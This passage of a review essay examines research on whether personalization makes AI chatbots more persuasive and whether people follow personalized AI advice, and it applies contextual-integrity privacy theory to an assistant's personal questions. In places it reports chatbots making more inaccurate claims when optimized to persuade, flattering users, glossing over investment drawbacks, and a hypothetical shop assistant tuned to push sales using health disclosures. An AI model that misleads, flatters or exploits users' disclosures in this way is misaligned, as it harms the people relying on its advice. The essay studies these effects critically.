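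On average, personalization made the chatbots 0.43 percentage points more persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The sample was large enough to show that the gain is real but small. A typical conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization added about a twentieth of that.

The 0.43 points that a profile adds probably understate how much chatbots gain from knowing about the person they are talking to, because people already reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Chatbots without a profile could still read and respond to everything the participant wrote. If someone opposed a tax because they had just started a business, the chatbot might learn this in the second message.

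Asking the chatbot for facts made a bigger difference. Each chatbot received one of eight instructions, and the most effective one, to use plenty of facts and evidence, was 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, a kind of tailoring that presents an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

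Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim corresponded to a rise of 0.30 points. By that estimate, personalization increased persuasiveness about as much as one and a half extra claims. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across the conditions they tested. This is an association, and an instruction to use facts may also change other things, such as how confident the chatbot sounds.

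Later work with human experts supports the same explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others. The AI was more persuasive, and it was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. The limit left less room for facts, which suggests that the amount of information contributed to the AI's advantage. It would also have left less room for tailoring, though, so the test doesn't completely separate the two effects.

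In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied chatbot conversations about candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. There too, the chatbots persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

### More facts and more false ones

Across the three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, about 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but most of the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

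| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | From 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | Down 2.2 points |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | Down 12.5 points |
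| Training the chatbot to imitate persuasive conversations (Llama models) | No significant change | Up 4.9 points |

The most likely reason is that a chatbot runs out of good facts. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. The first few facts in favour of a policy may be well known and easy to get right, but later ones are more likely to be obscure, stretched or invented. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

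Researchers tested whether the false claims themselves persuaded people. When they told one Llama model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, having more inaccurate claims didn't increase persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. False claims therefore look like a side effect of making many claims. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that trains a chatbot to persuade will get false claims even if it doesn't want them.

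Demanding more facts and training models in particular ways made them less accurate. A chatbot that knows nothing about its user can make the same false claims, so this loss of accuracy isn't evidence against personalization.

### Heart rates and live adverts

Most of these experiments used information that people supplied in a survey. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used signals that people can't easily withhold. They gave 24 people a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after every turn.

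Participants didn't know this during the first two conversations. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had their signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further (on a seven-point scale) towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. They moved at least one point in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

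These effects are much larger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the signals may not have caused them. The chatbot that received the signals was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, while the chatbot without them was not. In a pilot test, judges usually noticed emotional adaptation only when the chatbot had both the signals and the instructions, so the signals did change its replies. But Wei and colleagues didn't check whether the chatbot inferred the right emotions. Sending it somebody else's heart rate would have shown whether the person's own mattered.

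The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the signals. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without them. People may have been more impressed by a chatbot that stated its case than by one that kept asking them questions. If so, instructing the chatbot to ask fewer questions might work just as well as giving it data from a heart-rate sensor.

After the second conversation, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The difference in ratings then shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant, but the effect on opinions did not clearly shrink. Because everyone learned about the sensing at the same point, tiredness or practice could have contributed to the smaller difference in ratings. One participant said they knew the chatbot was using their signals but couldn't tell what it was doing with them.

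*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized adverts on Meta's platforms, where people were free to ignore them. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the adverts for four demographic groups, changing the tone, the themes or which details they emphasized. The personalized adverts did not get significantly more engagement than the ordinary ones, and for some groups certain strategies reduced it. Survey responses about the adverts' appeal sometimes differed from how people behaved on the platform.

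Meta's system helped decide who saw each advert, and personalized wording alone could shift delivery towards the intended group by up to 8%. Because the different versions may have reached somewhat different people, this comparison isolates the effect of personalization less well than a randomized experiment would. It is still a better guide to whether a company would gain anything by personalizing its adverts on Meta.

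### Why the experiments disagree

Personalization appears most effective when the generic message it is compared with is weak. Salvi and colleagues let GPT-4 write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which left little room for evidence and may have made it more important to choose an argument that suited the listener. Hackenburg and Margetts allowed 200 words for the generic message and asked for it to be persuasive, and personalization added nothing. A company that compares its new personalized assistant with a bland old one could easily credit the user's data for an improvement that better writing would have achieved.

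The type of personal information may matter too, but nobody has shown which type works best. Demographic facts are a poor guide to what an individual thinks. Being 50 and voting Republican doesn't explain why someone opposes sanctions. A participant's own explanation of their view should be much more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their chatbots these explanations, but the gain was still below 1 point, so crude data probably isn't the only reason for the disappointing political results. Wei's signals differed from both types because they changed during the conversation. But the experiment had 24 participants and its result has several other possible explanations, so it is weak evidence that changing signals are more persuasive.

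Some topics give a writer more to tailor than others. An advert for a trip to Rome can tell each reader about the part they would enjoy, such as the nightclubs or the ruins, which is useful information as well as flattery. Sneakers have fewer features to choose from, and the reasons for supporting NATO are much the same for a plumber and a teacher. Salvi and colleagues found a clear advantage for personalized GPT-4 over humans on topics where people held weak or moderate opinions, but not on those where they felt strongly. The estimate for strongly held opinions was very imprecise, however, so this is only weak evidence that firm views resist tailoring.

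The studies also measured different outcomes. Asking people whether an advert is persuasive tends to produce larger effects than asking them to act. In one of Matz's studies, each person saw only one version of an advert or speech. They rated matching messages as more effective, but didn't offer significantly more money for the phone or the politician's campaign. People can recognize that a message is aimed at somebody like them without wanting what it promotes. Ratings don't always overstate the effect, though. In the second donation experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's personalized and generic posts equally, but personalized posts overall raised more money.

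For political arguments, the 0.43-point estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from a study with by far the largest sample, a strong comparison and a measure of changed opinions. It is compatible with most of the smaller studies, which could not have detected an effect of that size. The evidence that the wrong profile does harm is nearly as good, since both Hackenburg and Margetts and Caffier and colleagues found it, though not for every issue or outcome. A company therefore risks losing more from inaccurate personal data than it could gain from accurate data, at least when it uses the data only for persuasion.

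### From political messages to requested advice

In these political experiments, the chatbot argued for a side, and participants hadn't asked for advice and often had a view already. A person who asks an assistant about back pain wants an answer and may have no opinion about painkillers. They might follow any sensible recommendation, in which case personalized wording would add little. Or they might be easier to influence than someone in a debate, because they think the assistant is on their side and don't look for weaknesses in its advice. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

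Whether a country should impose sanctions on China doesn't depend on the reader's age or religion, so a chatbot can use those facts only to choose and word its arguments. The assistant in the earlier example did much the same when it asked about people's worries and then recommended ibuprofen to everyone in a reassuring tone. The political results are a reasonable guide to personalization that changes only the arguments and wording, and they suggest that it usually adds little persuasive power.

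The political experiments are a poor guide to what happens when a personal fact changes the recommendation. Warning someone on Eliquis about ibuprofen is personalization, but it also gives them a relevant fact, the kind of content that persuaded people in those experiments. The 0.43-point estimate therefore shouldn't be taken as a limit on how persuasive personalized advice can be. Studies of advice itself are needed to test whether people follow it more often when it is personalized in this way.

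Participants in the UK experiments spent about nine minutes discussing an issue with a chatbot they had never used before. An assistant with a memory can return to a subject for months, and it may know about debts, illnesses and fears that no political survey asked about. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, so the effects of repeated conversations could add up. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't report whether the small part of the effect due to personalization lasted equally well.

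The finding that facts persuade people seems more likely to apply to advice than the finding about tailoring. An answer full of specific figures will probably convince users, who seldom have time to check 25 claims about a pension or a drug. Whether that is dangerous depends partly on what the developer trained the assistant to do. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomized trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Talking to an AI about political issues increased people's belief in true information and reduced their belief in misinformation as much as their own internet searches did. So the loss of accuracy in the persuasion experiments is not inevitable whenever an AI supplies facts. But a shop that trained its assistant to say whatever sold the most ibuprofen would be optimizing it to persuade customers, as in the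 reward-model experiment.

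## Whether people follow personalized advice more and benefit from it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested whether people follow advice from a chatbot that knows something about them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, to talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Most talked to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed the advice.

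Each person chose one of the three subjects and answered 16 questions about it, along with questionnaires about their background, mood and health. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. Eight of the groups formed a 2 × 2 × 2 design that varied whether the chatbot received the person's answers, whether its instructions stressed safety, and whether those instructions called for specific, actionable advice. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest instead.

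When the chatbot had the personal information, 77.7% of people said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The 95% interval for this 4.1-point difference runs from 0.2 to 8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The instructions about safety and actionable advice made no clear difference.

Everyone had answered the questions, including the people whose chatbot never saw the answers. Any effect of being asked was therefore the same in both groups, so the experiment measures the effect of using personal context. The chatbot without the answers could also learn a good deal in 20 minutes, since people were describing their own problems to it. As in the political experiments, the profile could make a difference only if it added to what people were already revealing.

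The figures also depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Someone who got a vague suggestion, such as talking more openly with their partner, could easily say they had followed it. Even in the hobby group, 59.5% reported following the chatbot's advice. Self-reporting probably inflates all the percentages, but it would explain the gap between 73.6% and 77.7% only if personalized advice was easier to remember or harder to admit ignoring.

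People weren't much more careful when more was at stake. The researchers had GPT-4o, the same model that gave the advice, rate how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main suggestion in each conversation was. People followed more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes, so if important advice had been wrong, there would have been a good chance that the person acted on it.

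### Well-being after two or three weeks

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety, into one well-being score. The table compares the groups' changes in well-being at the follow-up.

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized advice against non-personalized advice | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Personalized advice against talking about hobbies | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
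| All advice against talking about hobbies | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

These results are compatible if the people who got non-personalized advice scored about 0.05 points below the hobby group. In that case, personalized advice was slightly better than non-personalized advice but no better than a conversation about hobbies. The differences are also very small. Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation of about one point, and few people would notice a difference of 0.05.

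Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than people who had discussed a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues think personal information probably offset the negative effect of dwelling on a problem. They could be right, but by the follow-up the advice groups as a whole no longer scored clearly below the hobby group, so there may have been little negative effect left to offset.

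Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether advice was better than nothing. General well-being may also be the wrong measure for some advice. A person who follows a suggestion to have a mole checked could live several years longer without feeling any happier three weeks later.

The researchers didn't score whether the advice was right, but they did screen it for harm. They trained a model on thousands of examples rated by clinicians, career coaches and counsellors. The model checked each of the chatbot's messages, and the chatbot rewrote any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

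Advice could be harmless but useless, such as telling someone with an excellent CV to spend a weekend improving it. Accuracy would also have been difficult to score, because even on how harmful an answer was, the professionals' agreement was only slight to fair. The 4-point rise is therefore in the uptake of advice whose accuracy is unknown.

### Five days of relationship advice

In Google DeepMind's relationship-advice trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that personalization at first made people less willing to act on advice. After the first conversation, the group whose chatbot had a survey profile scored 0.39 points lower on a seven-point scale of willingness, and the group whose chatbot was to receive summaries of earlier conversations scored 0.34 points lower, both compared with the group with no personalization.

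Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got used to it. This could explain the survey group's result, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories on the first day. It did have the same instructions to personalize, which Akbulut and colleagues say may explain the drop.

The instructions said that very few answers should be generic, which is hard to follow without information about the user. They also told the personalized chatbots to match the user's tone and avoid dramatic language, but the printed instructions for the other chatbot don't include that line. Since scores fell by nearly the same amount in both personalized groups, the instructions could account for most of the survey group's drop too. People in all three groups also found the chatbot's behaviour about equally appropriate, which would be surprising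 if the two personalized groups had found it intrusive.

Willingness to act on the advice rose over the week in every group, and fastest in the survey group. By the fifth day, the survey group was still about 0.2 points behind on the fitted trends, and the memory group about 0.3. Akbulut and colleagues did not register this outcome in advance or correct for the number of outcomes they tested, so the exact sizes are somewhat uncertain.

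Personalization didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot either. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale whether or not the chatbot had any information about them. A company that added memory and then saw its users grow attached could easily mistake the effect of repeated contact for an effect of memory.

In the paperclip task at the end of the week, everyone saw the same 20 suggested uses, ten of which the researchers considered impossible. Neither personalized group accepted significantly more of the impossible ones. This is a somewhat imprecise measure of overreliance, because the "impossible" uses included replacing a compass needle, which a magnetized paperclip can do. The memory group accepted, on average, about half a suggestion more from the plausible ten. If that result is real, memory made people more willing to accept good suggestions without clearly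 making them more willing to accept bad ones. But it comes from an exploratory analysis (p = 0.027), and the increase in the survey group was smaller and not significant.

People also told the chatbot more about themselves as the week went on. A model counted the personal disclosures in each conversation, and the count rose by about 0.25 a day in the memory group and 0.16 in the group without personalization. The memory group averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation and the other group 3.04, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Yet people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were disclosing more.

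The results may differ from the British ones because the chatbots had different kinds of information. Luettgau's participants picked a problem and answered questions about it. Akbulut's participants discussed assigned topics, beginning with a "blueprint" for a future relationship, and their survey profiles covered things like politics and diet, which don't help much with a blueprint. The studies also used different measures, since one asked people the same day what they intended to do and the other asked weeks later what they had done.

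### An adviser that misunderstands its client

Personal context can also lead people to worse decisions if the assistant gets it wrong. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 60 people at a university play an invented investor, such as a cautious planner who wants regular dividends. A chatbot interviewed them for about five minutes about the investor's preferences. It then discussed four companies, one at a time, and the participants ranked the companies by how much they wanted to invest in each.

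Of the three studies, only this one has a standard of accuracy that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Each investor had three preferences, and a financial expert had scored every company by how many of those preferences it met. The researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

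| Adviser | Average correlation with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Ignored the interview | 0.11 |
| Used the interview | 0.31 |
| Used an interview that had captured most of the preferences | 0.48 |
| Used an interview that had missed most of them | −0.23 |

The chatbots identified 70% of the preferences on average, while a human expert with the same instructions identified 85%. For an investor who liked both risk and undervalued companies, the chatbots identified only 53%, about the same as guessing. Some participants confused growth stocks, which investors expect to expand quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company is worth. The model, a small version of Llama 3.1, also sometimes recorded preferences that contradicted what the person had said. A current model would probably do this less often, but some users would still confuse the terms.

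Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that after a failed interview, the chatbot steers people towards the wrong investments. That is plausible, because the chatbot then bases its advice on the wrong goals, but the evidence is weak. The averages imply that only about seven of the 29 people who tried this adviser had a failed interview. Someone who confuses growth with value may also rank companies badly whoever advises them, so the same confusion could cause both the failed interview and the bad ranking.

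Participants felt about equally well understood by the adviser that used their interview answers and the one that interviewed them but ignored what they said. They rated how well each understood their needs at 5.72 and 5.76 out of 7, respectively. A sample of 29 could miss a modest difference, but after several minutes of answering questions, people apparently assumed that their answers affected the advice. The man in the Wayfinding AI study who felt more confident because the chatbot had asked questions may have made the same assumption.

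Another 31 people compared two advisers that both used the interview, one extroverted and agreeable, the other conscientious and more anxious. People's rankings were closer to the expert's with the conscientious adviser (0.26 against 0.12), but they were more willing to use the extroverted one again (5.46 against 4.89 out of 7). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over an investment's serious drawbacks. Takayanagi and colleagues report a significant result only for the preference, so the difference in advice quality is less certain.

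### Seeming personal

People can feel that a text describes them when it describes nearly everyone. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a test about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly taken from a newsstand astrology book. One statement was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which 38 of the 39 students marked as true.

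On average, students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 4.3 out of 5 for how well it revealed their character. They also approved of the test, although the sketch was not based on it. The least impressed student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4.

Forer used the term "personal validation" for checking a description by asking the person it describes. He argued that this is worthless when the statements apply to everybody. Users' ratings of AI advice have the same problem. An assistant that writes "I know you've had a lot on your plate lately" before recommending ibuprofen will seem perceptive to most people with back pain, even if it has no information about them.

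But Forer told every student that the sketch was personal, so his experiment couldn't show how much that claim affected their agreement. They might have agreed just as readily with a page headed "What most people are like". Forer also asked them only to judge the description, not to act on it.

Forer's follow-up shows that self-reports can be unreliable. Three weeks after he revealed the trick, he asked the students to recall their ratings. Of the 16 present who had given the sketch full marks, eight remembered giving it a lower rating. Luettgau's participants had no comparable embarrassment that might distort their memories, but they too were reporting on themselves after two or three weeks.

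Research on giving up smoking includes the comparison that Forer left out. Tailored booklets normally base their advice on a smoker's answers to a questionnaire. In "placebo tailoring", the booklet contains personal touches but gives the same advice about smoking as a standard one. An early experiment with 240 smokers compared a standard booklet with a slightly personalized one and a heavily personalized one. Smokers rated the booklet more highly the more personal it looked. Their readiness to change and their confidence showed only a trend in the same direction.

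*Do Expectancies Influence Outcomes for Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages?* (Webb, 2005), a follow-up, found stronger effects. It randomly assigned 205 smokers to a standard booklet or a heavily personalized placebo. Smokers who got the placebo rated the content higher, were readier to quit and made more progress towards quitting, though such progress can fall well short of giving up cigarettes. Webb also sent some of the smokers a letter beforehand that praised the kind of booklet they were about to receive. With either booklet, the letter improved their opinion of the content and their readiness to quit.

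In a parallel from medicine, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) reported a randomized trial in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*. They found that a treatment with no active component had a stronger placebo effect when they presented it as personalized.

These findings are consistent with the political experiments in which false personalization backfired. Those messages suited somebody other than the reader, whereas a placebo-tailored booklet adds personal touches to advice that suits nearly every smoker. The extra uptake is welcome because quitting is good advice for practically all of them. But the same technique could also lead more people to follow bad advice, such as that of the assistant that recommends ibuprofen to everyone.

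### Wanting it and keeping it

People want personalized answers to some questions but not others. In Wang and colleagues' survey of 1,200 Americans, respondents wanted a personalized answer to 48.5% of requests for advice and 41.1% of health questions. Personalization was most popular for deciding what to make for dinner (66%) and describing one's strengths and weaknesses in a job interview (63%).

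The same researchers had 800 people ask their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts a set of standard questions. Among ChatGPT users, 68% hadn't known before the study that it kept saved memories, but 91% said they would keep using memory. Among Gemini users, 92% said they would keep using personalization from their search history. At the end, after seeing the answers, only 26% of ChatGPT users and 27% of Gemini users chose to keep personalization on.

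This striking drop may overstate people's disappointment. The researchers had told everyone to switch personalization on for the study, so some participants may have just been restoring their old settings. The researchers also didn't measure whether these people would have followed personalized advice. Someone who is unsettled that an assistant remembers their divorce can still follow its advice about their flat.

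### Three explanations for higher uptake

If people follow advice more often when an assistant has their personal information, the reason may be that the advice fits them better, that the wording appeals to them more, or that they feel the assistant knows them. The table shows which of these reasons could produce a difference in each comparison.

| Comparison | Better fit | Better wording | Feeling known |
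|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau: chatbot with or without the person's answers | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Takayanagi: adviser that used or ignored the interview | Possible | Possible | Unlikely, since people felt equally understood |
| Takayanagi: extroverted or conscientious adviser | Unlikely, since both used the interview | Possible | Unlikely, since people felt equally understood |
| Webb: personalized or standard booklet | No, since the advice was the same | Only through the personal touches | Possible |
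| Akbulut: the same paperclip suggestions after different chatbots | No | No | Possible |

Luettgau and colleagues measured the most important outcome, whether people say they acted on an AI's advice, but their comparison can't separate the possible explanations. They favour better fit, because a chatbot with personal information could suggest things that were more feasible and useful for that person. They can rule out the amount of advice as an explanation, because the chatbots gave about the same amount with and without the information.

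There is weak evidence both that personalization improves advice and that it only makes advice more persuasive. People who followed the chatbot's advice rated it higher for making them feel better than did people who hadn't followed it, and this gap was 0.2 points larger on a five-point scale when the advice was personalized. Better-fitting advice could explain this, but so could warmth towards the chatbot. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them more. This suggests that wording affects whether people follow advice, although people who enjoy flattery may both prompt more of it and be more willing to do what a chatbot suggests.

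The evidence is mixed on whether people follow advice more when they feel known. By the end of Akbulut's trial, people in the personalized groups rated their chatbot 0.8 to 0.9 points higher than other participants did on questions such as whether it seemed to know them well. Yet they were no more willing to act on its advice, and at the start they had been less willing. In Webb's experiment, personal touches alone changed smokers' behavior. Perhaps a chatbot that replies to everything a person types already feels fairly personal, so a profile adds less to it than a name adds to a printed booklet. No experiment has directly compared these two effects.

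Takayanagi's comparison gives the best evidence that personal context can improve the decision itself. People chose more suitable companies when the adviser had understood their goals, though they didn't feel better understood. But the study was small and used pretend investors, and it can't show how often real clients would follow the adviser.

A recommendation may fit a person better only because it matches what they were already planning to do. Suppose someone mentions in the questionnaire that they have been meaning to take up running, and the chatbot recommends running. If they have been out twice three weeks later, they can truthfully report that they followed its advice, even though they might have gone running anyway. Uptake would rise even if the chatbot had changed nothing. If that happened often, it would help explain how people could follow more of the advice and end up no happier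 than those who had talked about their hobbies.

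## Which personal questions fit the purpose of the conversation

An assistant that asks about blood thinners before advising on an ibuprofen dose is doing what a pharmacist would do. The company behind it could then use the answer to choose which adverts the user sees. Many users would object to that, even though they freely gave the same information to get advice on the dose.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain objections like this one. Under the theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Nissenbaum (2019) stresses in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that privacy in this sense differs from secrecy. Giving or collecting personal information is not wrong in itself, and a patient who tells a doctor everything has lost no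 privacy.

### Five parameters

Judging a flow of information requires specifying five parameters. Three are people or organisations: the sender, the recipient and the subject (the person the information is about). The fourth is the type of information. The fifth is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information is passed on. Consent is the best-known example, but information can also flow in confidence, in exchange for something, or because the law requires it.

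People are identified by their role, so telling a fact to someone who is acting as your doctor differs from telling the same person as your neighbour. The table applies the parameters to an answer to "Do you take blood thinners?"

| Parameter | Advice on a dose | Choosing an advert | Wording a sales message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | The assistant's company | The company, from its record of the conversation |
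| Recipient | The assistant, as a health adviser | An advertiser, or the company's own advertising department | The same assistant, as a seller |
| Subject | The user | The user | The user |
| Type of information | Whether the user takes a blood thinner | A probable heart or clotting problem | A probable worry about bleeding |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to get safe advice | Without asking again | Without asking again |

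With the advert, only the person the information is about stays the same. The type of information changes too, because a company can infer a likely illness from a medicine. Nissenbaum's example is the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. She argues that if a company may not collect a fact directly, inferring it from other information doesn't entitle the company to it.

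The sales message is a harder case. If a shop's assistant says "People on blood thinners can't be too careful" to sell an expensive heat pack, the user's information hasn't reached anyone new. The assistant's role has changed from adviser to seller, but the shop could reply that it was always both. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter, the use of the information, and Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded. With that addition, the objection is straightforward because the shop used the fact for a different purpose from the one the user gave it for.

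Breaking a norm counts against a practice but doesn't prove it wrong. Nissenbaum then asks whose interests the new flow serves, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting. The last question bears on the accuracy of advice, because patients who fear that their medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. In the earlier calculation, the question about blood thinners became worthless once more than about a third of the people who take them said no. A company that uses people's answers to health questions for advertising could therefore make its own health advice worse.

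### Questions and leaks

A personal question creates a flow of information from the user to the assistant. Most privacy tests of language models start when the assistant already has the information and might pass it on. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that applied contextual integrity to language models. The works about agents mainly examined whether an agent tells an outside party more than a task requires, for example when it writes an email or fills in a form. An assistant that asked about a user's religion, income and HIV status before recommending a painkiller could pass such a test if it told nobody else.

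Ngong and colleagues developed a method that rewrites users' prompts to remove details that don't suit the conversation. It deals with what users volunteer and doesn't address what a chatbot should ask them.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also fault eight of the nine works for replacing appropriate flow with something narrower, such as preventing leaks, sharing less data or obeying the law. The *CI Washing Bingo* card from privaci.info lists these and other misuses, including treating a user's own privacy settings as social norms. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, had already argued against relying this heavily on consent, because doing so assumes people can understand everything relevant when they agree.

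### Hard cases

Suppose a user writes, "My back has been terrible since the divorce, and I'm drinking too much. What can I take?" The drinking is relevant because heavy drinking makes both ibuprofen and paracetamol riskier. The divorce isn't, but the assistant does nothing wrong by being told about it, and neither would a pharmacist. However, a pharmacist wouldn't write it in the customer's file, and the user's openness doesn't entitle an assistant to save it or use it to sell something. Consumers seem to agree. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, in research quoted in Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, found that people considered commercial use of information inappropriate even when the person had willingly disclosed it.

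Facts about a friend are more difficult because the user is sharing someone else's information. Someone who asks what painkiller to buy for a friend on warfarin is doing the friend a favour, and people ask pharmacists similar questions all the time. But a user who wants advice about a friend's failing marriage may be passing on what the friend told them in confidence, and that confidence still applies when they are talking to a machine. The user can often respect it by leaving out the friend's name, which the assistant rarely needs. An assistant that asks for the name, or records warfarin as one of the user's own medicines, has gone beyond what the question required.

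An established norm can also be a bad one. One of Nissenbaum's examples of an ordinary norm is that people don't ask coworkers about their salaries. This norm arguably helps employers underpay anyone who doesn't know what the others earn. For a user deciding whether to ask for a raise, colleagues' pay may be the most useful fact. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default because she thinks they usually represent a compromise between many interests, but the answers to her further questions about interests, values and purposes can override that default. Here the answers seem to favour asking about colleagues' pay, at least if the colleagues were happy to share the figures.

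Critics think this presumption is too strong. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) worries about cases where technology raises new kinds of moral problem. Lisa Austin, a legal scholar, has argued that once a society gets used to public surveillance, the theory can't explain what privacy people have lost. In *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, O'Neill (2022) defends a "principled presumptive conservatism" that includes a way to re-evaluate existing norms. Nissenbaum concedes that some norms exist because they suit the powerful, and hopes that careful analysis will expose them.

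That reply works only if people carry out the analysis. Diamantis cites a survey of computer science papers that adopted contextual integrity. None of the papers had based their technical work on its ethical part. An engineer who only looks up the existing norm would teach an assistant never to ask about colleagues' pay.

### Settings without settled norms

The same chatbot may act as a pharmacist, a shop and a friend within ten minutes, so AI assistants don't fit neatly into any existing setting. One way to handle this is to borrow norms from the nearest familiar setting. For example, Nissenbaum compared web searches to library searches and concluded that search companies should keep them as confidential as librarians do.

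Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, considers this comparison invalid. If norms are legitimate because they developed in one setting and serve its purposes, they lose that legitimacy when applied in another. Prégent adds that a setting usually has several norms, and the choice between them depends on the evaluator's own politics and ethics.

Nissenbaum now says that an evaluator doesn't have to find a precedent. It may be enough to map the flow with the five parameters and then consider interests, values and purposes directly. This answers the first objection but makes the second more pressing, because the evaluation now depends entirely on the evaluator's judgement.

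Diamantis thinks companies would exploit that freedom. A neutral judge applying the theory to a dispute between a company and a customer would have no ranking of the relevant values, which Nissenbaum says include autonomy, democracy, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth. The parties would also disagree about the setting. A customer may describe a search engine as a library, while Google describes its users as consumers. Companies can pay for better arguments, bring more cases and try again after a defeat. A bad practice that survives in court for long enough can become the norm against which judges assess the next one.

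This is a strong argument against making the theory a legal standard on its own. But Diamantis doesn't try to show that other theories would do better, and allows that they may all be worse. A rule based on consent is more definite, yet companies have satisfied it for years with documents that nobody reads. Diamantis also reports that Nissenbaum and her regular co-authors have seldom answered their critics. Some researchers in the field do share the concern about companies' influence, and a report on privaci.info about a 2025 symposium describes the role of power in contextual integrity as under-theorized.

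When applied to an assistant's questions, the theory is most useful for spotting that something has changed between when the assistant asks for personal information and when that information is used. It helps less when people disagree about what kind of setting they are in.

### The least disclosure that is enough

A fact can suit the setting and still be unnecessary. The usual way to describe this is the privacy-utility trade-off, the relation between how much personal information a user discloses and how useful the resulting answer is. It can be written as a problem with a constraint:

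*choose the facts x that minimize D(x), subject to Q(x) ≥ q*

D(x) is how much the user gives up by disclosing those facts, Q(x) is the expected quality of the assistant's answer given those facts, and q is the quality the user requires. Solving this for every q gives a curve.

In the painkiller example, where 10% of people take a blood thinner, the user's answer raised the expected utility of the best advice from 6 to 9.6. If no other fact changes the choice of drug, the curve jumps at that answer and then stays flat, because further facts have zero value of information. A user who wants a score of 9 therefore has to disclose only that one fact, and disclosing more wouldn't raise the score to 9.7.

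The curve applies only if the user discloses the right facts first. Someone who starts with their home town will see no improvement and may conclude that the assistant needs more information. Irrelevant details sometimes make a real language model's answers worse, so the curve can also turn downwards.

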